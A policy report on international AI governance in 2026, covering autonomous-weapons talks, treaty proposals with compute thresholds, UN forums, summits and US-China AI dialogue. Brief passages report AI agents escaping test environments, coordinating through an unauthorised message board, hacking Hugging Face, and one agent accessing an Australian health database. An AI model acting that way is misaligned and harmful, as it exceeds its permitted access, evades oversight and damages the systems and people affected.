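*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last two days in detail. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the key parts of the proposal in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", which nobody in the room seemed able to explain. Overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Around two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

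Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. But news reports agree with him that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The sources differ somewhat on who was responsible for this outcome. Jurist names the United States and Russia together, while advocacy groups quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) mainly blamed Russia.

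Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Moving from "elements of an instrument" to an instrument is some progress, but the new mandate leaves the parties about where they were in 2023 on the question that divides them. Three days after the conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for binding negotiations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

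Consensus is hard to reach among the CCW's 128 parties. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Real governments do not decide independently, and a small state will rarely block a proposal alone, but a large power with a strong interest in the weapons can do so much more easily. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough even if every party had voted. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted might therefore have adopted the proposal, if those merely open to it had voted in favour.

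Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as other governments did to agree a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. The CCW's consensus rule gives reluctant powers a veto, but it also means that the states a treaty most needs to restrain have accepted any text that emerges. A ban without those states may still do some good if many countries use the weapon or if the ban makes the weapon disreputable. A treaty without them would achieve less for the most advanced AI, because a few companies in a few countries build it.

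### What AI safety treaties would require

Most proposals for AI safety treaties would regulate the development of powerful models before anyone uses them, a stage that the Council of Europe's convention largely leaves out. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and added their own, a "conditional" treaty. Under this treaty, developers could continue to train models above a set size, but only under strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could order them to pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

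Nearly all the proposals define size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can be more dangerous. Compute is also suited to inspection because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers. A model's abilities and the quality of its data are less practical measures, because developers can't reliably predict abilities before training and there is no agreed way to measure data quality. But the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern that could weaken, so some researchers want thresholds that combine several measures.

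Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals including draft treaties by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil and by Tolga Bilge, a plan from the campaign group PauseAI, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, and a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues.

| Proposal | Threshold for regulation | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ operations | An international body to monitor and enforce; in a related paper, only a multinational consortium may build models above 10²⁴ |
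| Bilge | 10²³ operations | Only a joint international laboratory may build models above the threshold, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | An international body certifies states, which restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ operations, as well as model size and expected abilities | An international AI safety agency |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A "tolerable" level of risk, with no fixed number | A joint laboratory above that level; a ban above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards exist |
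| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold | Audits of models, security and governance; safety institutes can order a pause |

The highest of these numerical thresholds is ten thousand times the lowest. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so Miotti and Wasil's threshold and Bilge's would both cover it. A low threshold makes it harder to build a dangerous model just below it, but it covers many more developers and makes agreement less likely.

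The conditional treaty would combine three audits. The first would test the model, and the second would check whether the developer could protect it from theft. The third would examine how the company manages risk, including its emergency plans and whether its staff take safety seriously. Nuclear inspectors already make similar checks by visiting plants, reading procedures and interviewing employees.

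Deciding when to order a pause would be much harder. Tests can't currently certify that a model is safe, as the UK's AI safety institute has acknowledged, and small changes in a test's wording can alter the result. Luca Righetti, a researcher, points out that the results are also hard to interpret. A model that can't answer difficult biology questions probably can't help an amateur build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may not be able to help either. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better with the model than without it.

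Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers show that it is safe, as companies must in other high-risk industries. They concede that nobody can yet fully explain how these systems reach their conclusions. If the evidence is unclear, training would stop under their rule but continue under the one Righetti assumes. Since the evidence will often be unclear, the choice between these rules may affect developers more than the threshold does.

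Governments would also need to trust one another's AI safety institutes. According to research cited by Scholefield and colleagues, the most sensitive tests require security clearances and deep access to the model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models built in its own country. An American institute might therefore have to accept a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model is safe, and vice versa. At the time of their review, China had no official AI safety institute, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

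### Why many of the authors want binding form

Governments and companies have made many voluntary promises on AI, but people who propose AI treaties generally consider these promises too weak to restrain states competing for a lead. They also expect verification to require cooperation between countries, because the chip supply chain crosses many borders.

Verification is probably the best reason for a treaty. A state that admits foreign inspectors to its data centres risks exposing commercial and military secrets. It will want equal access in return, limits on what the inspectors may copy, and a procedure for disputes. Governments can include these terms in a non-binding document, but they may hesitate to rely on it when so much is at stake. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which several authors take as a model, was founded on a binding statute approved in 1956, and the 1968 Nuclear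 Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded its role.

A binding agreement also helps states enforce rules against companies. An order to pause could cost a developer a lot of money, so the developer might well challenge it in court. A treaty can oblige each state to pass a law that would survive such a challenge. It can also require states to fund a shared inspectorate, which would otherwise depend on voluntary contributions.

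Trager and colleagues propose using trade, rather than legal force, to press states to comply. An international body would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Governments would then have a commercial reason to comply, even without a new treaty. This might work on a small country that needs access to large markets, but it is less likely to work on the United States or China, because many certified states would find it painful to stop buying from either.

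Other researchers doubt that a treaty is feasible in the near future. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whom the review also cites, point to rivalry between the great powers, different approaches to regulation in the United States, China and the EU, and the "painstaking process" of negotiation and ratification. They expect non-binding agreements and statements of principle to come first and perhaps lead to stronger agreements.

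### Would the treaty be out of date before it took force?

Slow treaty-making is a particular problem for rules based on compute, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with fewer operations. The Council of Europe needed about five years to get from its first committee to an adopted text. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Over five years, a model that initially took 10²⁵ operations would come to need about 4 × 10²², less than half a percent of the original figure. If negotiators had set the threshold at 10²⁵ on the first day, developers could by the end build models as capable as those it was meant to cover while staying far below it.

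Frequent revision would solve most of this. Under the same assumption, a threshold updated every year would be off by a factor of about three at most. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who studied compute thresholds in domestic regulation, suggest that revisions may be needed as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20%.

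The objection applies less to other parts of a treaty, such as a right to inspect data centres or a duty to report serious accidents, which would stay useful even if training became more efficient. The Council of Europe avoided the problem by making its convention "essentially technology-neutral". That should help the convention last, but it gives developers no numerical limit that an inspector could check.

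In a framework convention, states first agree on broad aims and institutions, then add detailed obligations in protocols. This is meant to let the rules change while the main text stays stable. According to Scholefield and colleagues, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend this form for AI, partly because separate treaties on each issue could fragment international law. To keep the convention from becoming too vague, they would list the likely protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them, and set up verification arrangements straight away. Cass-Beggs and colleagues have sketched nine possible protocols.

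Protocols can still be slow, because each is usually a separate treaty that states have to ratify. The UN climate convention took effect in 1994. Its Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997 but did not take effect until 2005, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. The CCW is also a framework convention, with five protocols, and in November its parties could not agree to start negotiating a sixth.

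A better precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two-thirds of the parties voting can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, as long as they include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, and normally take effect six months after official notice, without new ratification. An AI treaty could let its parties lower a compute threshold in the same way. A treaty therefore need not be out of date before it takes force, but a framework convention avoids this problem only if its parties accept a fast procedure for revision.

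Governments may not agree to let a vote among treaty members tighten the treaty's limits, because they would be accepting limits on their companies that they have not yet seen and might oppose. American senators would have particular reason to object, since they would be approving future restrictions in advance. In a treaty between the United States and China alone, which PauseAI regards as the two countries to prioritize, neither could be outvoted by third countries. But each revision would need both governments' consent, and possibly the Senate's. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let a joint commission change technical details without a formal amendment, but only if the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. A commission with the same powers could not lower a compute threshold, because that would affect both rights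 and obligations.

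## What do UN dialogues and AI summits achieve without binding rules?

Most international work on AI safety takes place in large non-binding forums, because treaties are slow and the leading AI powers resist demanding ones. The main forums are the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. No parliament has to ratify what they produce, but their procedures still take time, staff and political effort, and at the UN they have taken a lot.

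### Twenty-one months to a two-day meeting

UN members decided to create the Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, as part of a non-binding agreement, the Global Digital Compact. Negotiations over how the two would work began in January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, and by late June diplomats were on a third revision. The General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, 11 months after the original decision.

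Choosing the panel's members took almost six more months. There were more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 seats, according to the United Nations (2026). A United Nations record of the meeting shows that in February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, regretted that a vote was held. But the vote let the panel go ahead despite American opposition, which would have been enough to block it under the consensus rule that governs the talks on autonomous weapons.

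The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Four UN bodies shared the work of the secretariat. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

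### What the Geneva summary settled

The two co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, took up to two months to publish their summary. It was out by early September, under the headline CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In it they described four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

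- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

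None of these is a decision. They do not define a dangerous system, require developers to run any test or set a deadline. The first session did not even decide to hold the next one, now set for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, because the UN had announced it before the first began. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so none of them is committed to anything in it.

In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with thresholds for disclosure, and a negotiated declaration on AI and reliable information. Neither proposal is among the four points. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities in his Geneva speech, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Of these, only capacity is prominent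 in what the co-chairs wrote.

This is partly because governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations. They were the only group to do so, according to Tanner and colleagues, while most other groups ranked safety first. Campaigners who want the UN to restrain the largest developers therefore have to persuade many governments that would rather have computing power and trained staff.

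Diplomats had also kept expectations low. Participants at a February meeting said the Dialogue should first build trust and a shared understanding, but that its credibility depended on concrete outcomes, even small ones (United Nations Foundation, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy*, 2026). There was at least one in Geneva, where some states and UN agencies launched a coalition on children's rights and AI (5Rights Foundation, *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*). The coalition did not need the other delegations' consent. A universal forum may be most productive when it gives smaller groups an occasion to announce their own initiatives.

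Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the Dialogue for its reach, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they complain that researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms that delegates discussed. They want the Dialogue to separate out the questions that still need deliberation and to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines on the rest. The distinction is useful, but, as they acknowledge, the UN has no authority to enforce such measures. The Dialogue may also have little time to try, because its present mandate covers only one more session.

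### Scientists can move faster than delegates

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, human rights and children. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. It also found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lag behind.

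The panel also described a dilemma for governments. Good regulation depends on solid evidence, but a government that waits for it may miss its chance to prevent harm. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, still made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel's terms also ask for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

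Short briefs let the panel respond to events. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts that the panel had described the episode in a brief by the time the General Assembly opened in September. The brief took about two months, and the co-chairs took roughly as long to summarise a two-day meeting.

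The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is older than the UN report and came out of the Bletchley summit. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It is narrower than the UN report and concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how well the available safeguards work. The British government has provided the secretariat, and about 30 countries have nominated experts to advise the writers. This gives the report some official standing without requiring every government to approve every sentence.

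The report may already have had an effect in China. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and influence how officials there track problems. The remarks are anonymous, and Chinese officials might have arrived at similar categories anyway. If the participants are right, the non-binding report has helped give two rival powers a shared vocabulary, which no summit declaration has clearly done.

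### Summit promises from Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits have mostly produced declarations of shared principles, signed by governments, and occasional commitments by companies or smaller groups of states to carry out a specific task.

| Summit | Who signed | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Identify the risks of advanced AI together and build up the evidence | The International AI Safety Report; the first national safety institutes |
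| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China; separately, 16 companies | A network of safety institutes; a published safety framework from each company | The network met six months later; about a dozen companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No major new safety commitment |
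| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, through voluntary initiatives | Too early to judge; the next summit is in Geneva in 2027 |

The companies' promises at Seoul are the easiest to check. Each company agreed to publish a framework explaining how it measures severe risks and which risks it would consider intolerable, and promised not to deploy a model that exceeded the limit it had set. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published theirs by November 2024, and others followed, some after the deadline. The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai also signed, although the Chinese government had not signed the Seoul Declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* interprets the company's signature as a possible trial balloon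 by Beijing.

Publishing a safety framework is much easier than following it. A company that writes its own limit can set it high, or revise it when a new model comes close. Outsiders can see whether the framework exists, but they usually can't check whether the company followed it, because the relevant tests take place in its own laboratory. The Seoul commitments have therefore been effective at getting companies to explain their approach to safety, but may have done little to restrict what they do.

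More countries backed the later declarations, which committed them to less. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that the New Delhi statement contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI and that critics found it too generic to protect the public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more positive. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought it mattered most that there were any at all, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

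The promises probably became weaker partly because more countries joined, but the hosts also broadened the agenda. Britain had called a summit on safety, whereas France and India also wanted to discuss investment, access and development. The US administration that took office in January 2025 was far less interested in international rules than its predecessor. The Bletchley declaration was vague too, and that summit's results came from the smaller projects that a few governments then paid for.

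### The Paris Call

In autumn 2026, a series of security incidents made safety a central topic of these meetings again. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that on 21 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and perhaps an international oversight body. Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also wanted rapid incident reporting. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

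President Emmanuel Macron of France then gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, on 9 November to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the meeting.

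The signatories' promises vary in strength with their wording. They "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which anyone will be able to check. Developers "commit" to mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The Council of Europe's convention largely excludes training and internal use, so on this point a non-binding text sets a higher standard for companies than the treaty does. The commitment to outside evaluation is weaker, because developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

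The language on incidents is weaker still. The signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Seven weeks earlier, Bengio and Altman had both asked for more. The text also sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

Even so, the Paris Call took far less time than the Dialogue and is more specific. The host invited few participants, and those who disliked the text could stay away, so it could be settled quickly. Two of the companies that signed, OpenAI and Anthropic, build some of the most capable models, so their compliance would matter even though their own government did not join. But the Call gives neither company any assurance that Google, or a developer in China, will accept the same constraints.

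### Guterres's one-year deadline

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There, Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

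The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly about capacity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI in the Global South (roughly, developing countries). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would give every country access to a basic amount of computing power. Some of this would help with safety, because a country can't test a model without hardware and people who know how to use it. But none of it would slow or constrain anyone building the most dangerous systems.

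A Secretary-General can't impose a deadline on governments, and Guterres leaves office at the end of this month, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes. His successor must decide whether to keep pressing for it. UN members took 11 months to agree on the terms of a discussion forum and a panel with no power over anyone. A framework with real oversight would be much harder to agree on, and the United States has publicly said it doesn't want one.

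There are some reasons to take the call seriously. The second Dialogue falls in the middle of the year Guterres has allowed, and members will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027, so diplomats will have opportunities to work on it. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at this year's General Assembly debate, compared with only 5 speeches four years ago. The Assembly could also adopt a non-binding framework by majority vote, as it did when it appointed the panel. The most likely result by November 2027 is a text that most countries support and that relies on American and Chinese companies to cooperate voluntarily.

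### The network of AI safety institutes

Ten governments and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit to connect their AI safety institutes. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, it had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out the word "safety", as do the current names of the American and British institutes.

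Each institute answers to its own government and makes its own arrangements with companies. The American institute, for example, reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Through the network, the institutes compare methods and run joint tests, in which several examine the same model. In the first joint test, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025, members tested models in about ten languages, and then tested AI agents for leaks of private information, fraud and cyber risks.

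Such findings are useful because two governments can't rely on each other's results until they know why the results differ. The first joint test came about six months after the agreement at Seoul. In that time, UN members decided they wanted a Dialogue but had not begun to negotiate its terms.

The institutes are quicker because they can start with whichever members are willing and share testing software without instructions from a foreign ministry. If a result looks wrong, another institute can repeat the test. Members also have little reason to cheat, since a method that works helps each of them at home. These are close to the conditions under which Vabulas and Snidal expected an informal body to work well on its own.

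The institutes lose their advantage when the work involves secrets. Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote in the commentary *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the safest things to share are definitions of incidents, test software, lists of what to test for and lessons about setting up an institute. Test results are harder to share, because a company may refuse access to its model if it expects an institute to pass the findings on, and governments may not want to reveal how well a model can help with cyberattacks. The most sensitive tests might therefore be possible only among countries that already share intelligence.

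Technical staff also can't decide how much risk is acceptable. Adan and colleagues would leave that question out of the network because it is more about values than evidence. An institute can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task, but somebody with political authority has to decide what rate is acceptable and whether to stop the model's release. A network also can't make up for an institute's weak position within its own government. In June 2026, an American executive order gave the Treasury and two security agencies the lead on a voluntary scheme for early access to new models, and reduced the agency that houses the American institute to a consultative role. According to Tanner and colleagues, it isn't clear whether the new scheme will connect to the institute's testing.

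### Who gets a say?

Most countries, including China, were not among the network's founding members. Supporters of wider forums consider this unjust, because people everywhere bear the risks of AI. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia does not build models of that kind, but it belongs to the network. Most of the countries that might suffer a similar incident have no institute to investigate it and do not belong to the network. Global Partners Digital argues that people in the Global South are among the most exposed to harm from AI, yet have had the least influence over the rules.

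Practical reasons also favor including more countries. Models behave differently in different languages and settings, so testers from a few rich countries will miss some failures. Because anyone can run a downloaded model anywhere, a safety rule has gaps wherever governments ignore it. Those governments are more likely to apply rules they helped write. If they are invited to join only after powerful countries have settled everything, they will feel they are being asked to obey.

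One argument for small groups is that if the United States and China have about 90% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, an agreement between them would cover most of the development that could lead to catastrophe. Each further participant would add little coverage and, under a consensus rule, another possible veto. Another argument is that delay harms people, including those in the countries that inclusion is meant to protect, so involving all 193 member states does not make a rule fairer if it arrives too late. If the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, it grew by a factor of between 8 and 38 in the 21 months that the UN took to get from the Compact to its first session.

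Both arguments are strong, and they conflict less than they seem to. The need for everyone's agreement is the main thing that slows a forum down, and countries can take part without having to approve every decision. The UN panel has members from every region and still published quickly because governments don't have to approve its findings. Adan and colleagues similarly suggest that the network give full votes to countries with established institutes, places in working groups to those with newer efforts, and observer status to other countries, companies and researchers. They think this might also bring in Chinese institutions that some members would not accept as equals.

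Governments outside the leading group could therefore receive test results, incident warnings and training without slowing anyone down. That would be a large improvement for most of them and would not require a treaty, but it would not give them a say in how much danger a company in another country is allowed to create. The United States and China don't seem eager to share that decision, and each has been recruiting partners for its own initiative. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 parties have signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on chip and mineral supply. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that these initiatives would deepen the division between the United States and China. They doubted that the UN could achieve much of substance until the two countries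 cooperated on specific issues.

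## What have government-to-government talks achieved?

Official AI talks between the United States and China have been rare, even though two governments can negotiate without a conference, a secretariat or the consent of dozens of other states. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, and the next that both governments have confirmed was in New York in September 2026, 28 months later.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

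At a summit in California in November 2023, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold official AI talks. Their officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation.

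The American technical experts came to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese diplomats came to discuss export controls. In separate accounts published afterwards, the US government raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese government objected to American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

Poor preparation only partly explains the mismatch between the delegations. Beijing sees chip controls as the most important US policy on Chinese AI, so a Chinese delegation could hardly leave them out. An agreed agenda might have revealed the disagreement before anyone travelled, but it would not have resolved it.

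The clearest result of this period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's account included the same point. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The two governments were not negotiating about nuclear weapons themselves at the time, because China had suspended separate arms control talks four months earlier in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

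The two governments could agree partly because the promise required so little of them. Neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither has much reason to break the promise, and neither asked for verification. The promise also covers only the final decision. Both militaries can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise the person who decides. If such a system wrongly reported an attack, a president with a few minutes to respond would formally be in control but might have little other information.

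### Back to the table through trade

Biden left office in January 2025 without a second round of talks. The United States and China then spent much of the year in a tariff war, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng became the main negotiators. AI returned to the agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it.

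Bessent and He held the next talks on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, as part of their eighth round of trade consultations. The agenda also included tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

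Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. In the Oval Office he called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that on 26 September both governments announced (China in a one-page statement) that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of the dialogue in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

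The two governments use different names for what they agreed to discuss. China's foreign ministry calls it an AI dialogue, while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the term. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas most researchers use it for a system far more capable than any human. The difference could matter when officials define a reportable incident, because a channel for superintelligence in the researchers' sense might never be used to report that an ordinary model had escaped its test environment.

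### Did the November round take place?

Officials had left most of the substance for November. A person involved in China's negotiations said that time had been very short in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the next round by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television. Yuyuan Tantian expected the two sides to begin with how to classify risks and which incidents to report. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

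A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had still not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin column on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month.

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place or published any result from it. Officials may have met privately around the Shenzhen summit, or the round may have been delayed. The incident channel is therefore still an agreement in principle, with no public sign that either side has staffed it yet. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives their officials another chance to finish the work.

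The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But the official Chinese account, given in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention such an agreement. In it, Xi says only that the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and ensure that AI stays under human control.

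In Lima both governments published the same commitment, so either could later quote the other's words. In Shenzhen only the United States did. The leaders may well have agreed on the principle in conversation, but that leaves no public Chinese text for Chinese commanders to follow or American diplomats to cite.

### What the talks cost

Bilateral talks involve only two governments, but each still has to negotiate internally. On the American side, the lead passed from the National Security Council and the State Department to the Treasury. Chhabra left government and joined Anthropic, and the team that had prepared for Geneva broke up when the administration changed. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry led in Geneva and published the agreement of September 2026, while He Lifeng and the commerce ministry ran the talks in New York.

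The Treasury is a reasonable choice to lead because Bessent already knows his counterpart and his department helps lead the American scheme for early access to new models. But its usual expertise is in finance, and the American institute that tests models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. China also divides responsibility for AI, among its ministries for industry, science and public security and a separate internet regulator. A question about how a model escaped might therefore have to pass through several offices in each capital before anyone could answer it.

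Placing AI in the trade talks has given the AI dialogue regular meetings between people senior enough to make decisions, which it lacked after Geneva. It has also tied AI safety to disputes that have little to do with it, and the dialogue would lose its venue if the trade talks broke down. In September the governments extended their trade truce by only two months. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations.

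China has suspended useful contacts before to protest about something else. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled meetings on safety at sea and talks between military commanders. Beijing sees such contacts partly as a favour it can withdraw. The United States creates a similar problem when it announces new export controls just before a meeting, although its officials regard the controls and safety talks as separate.

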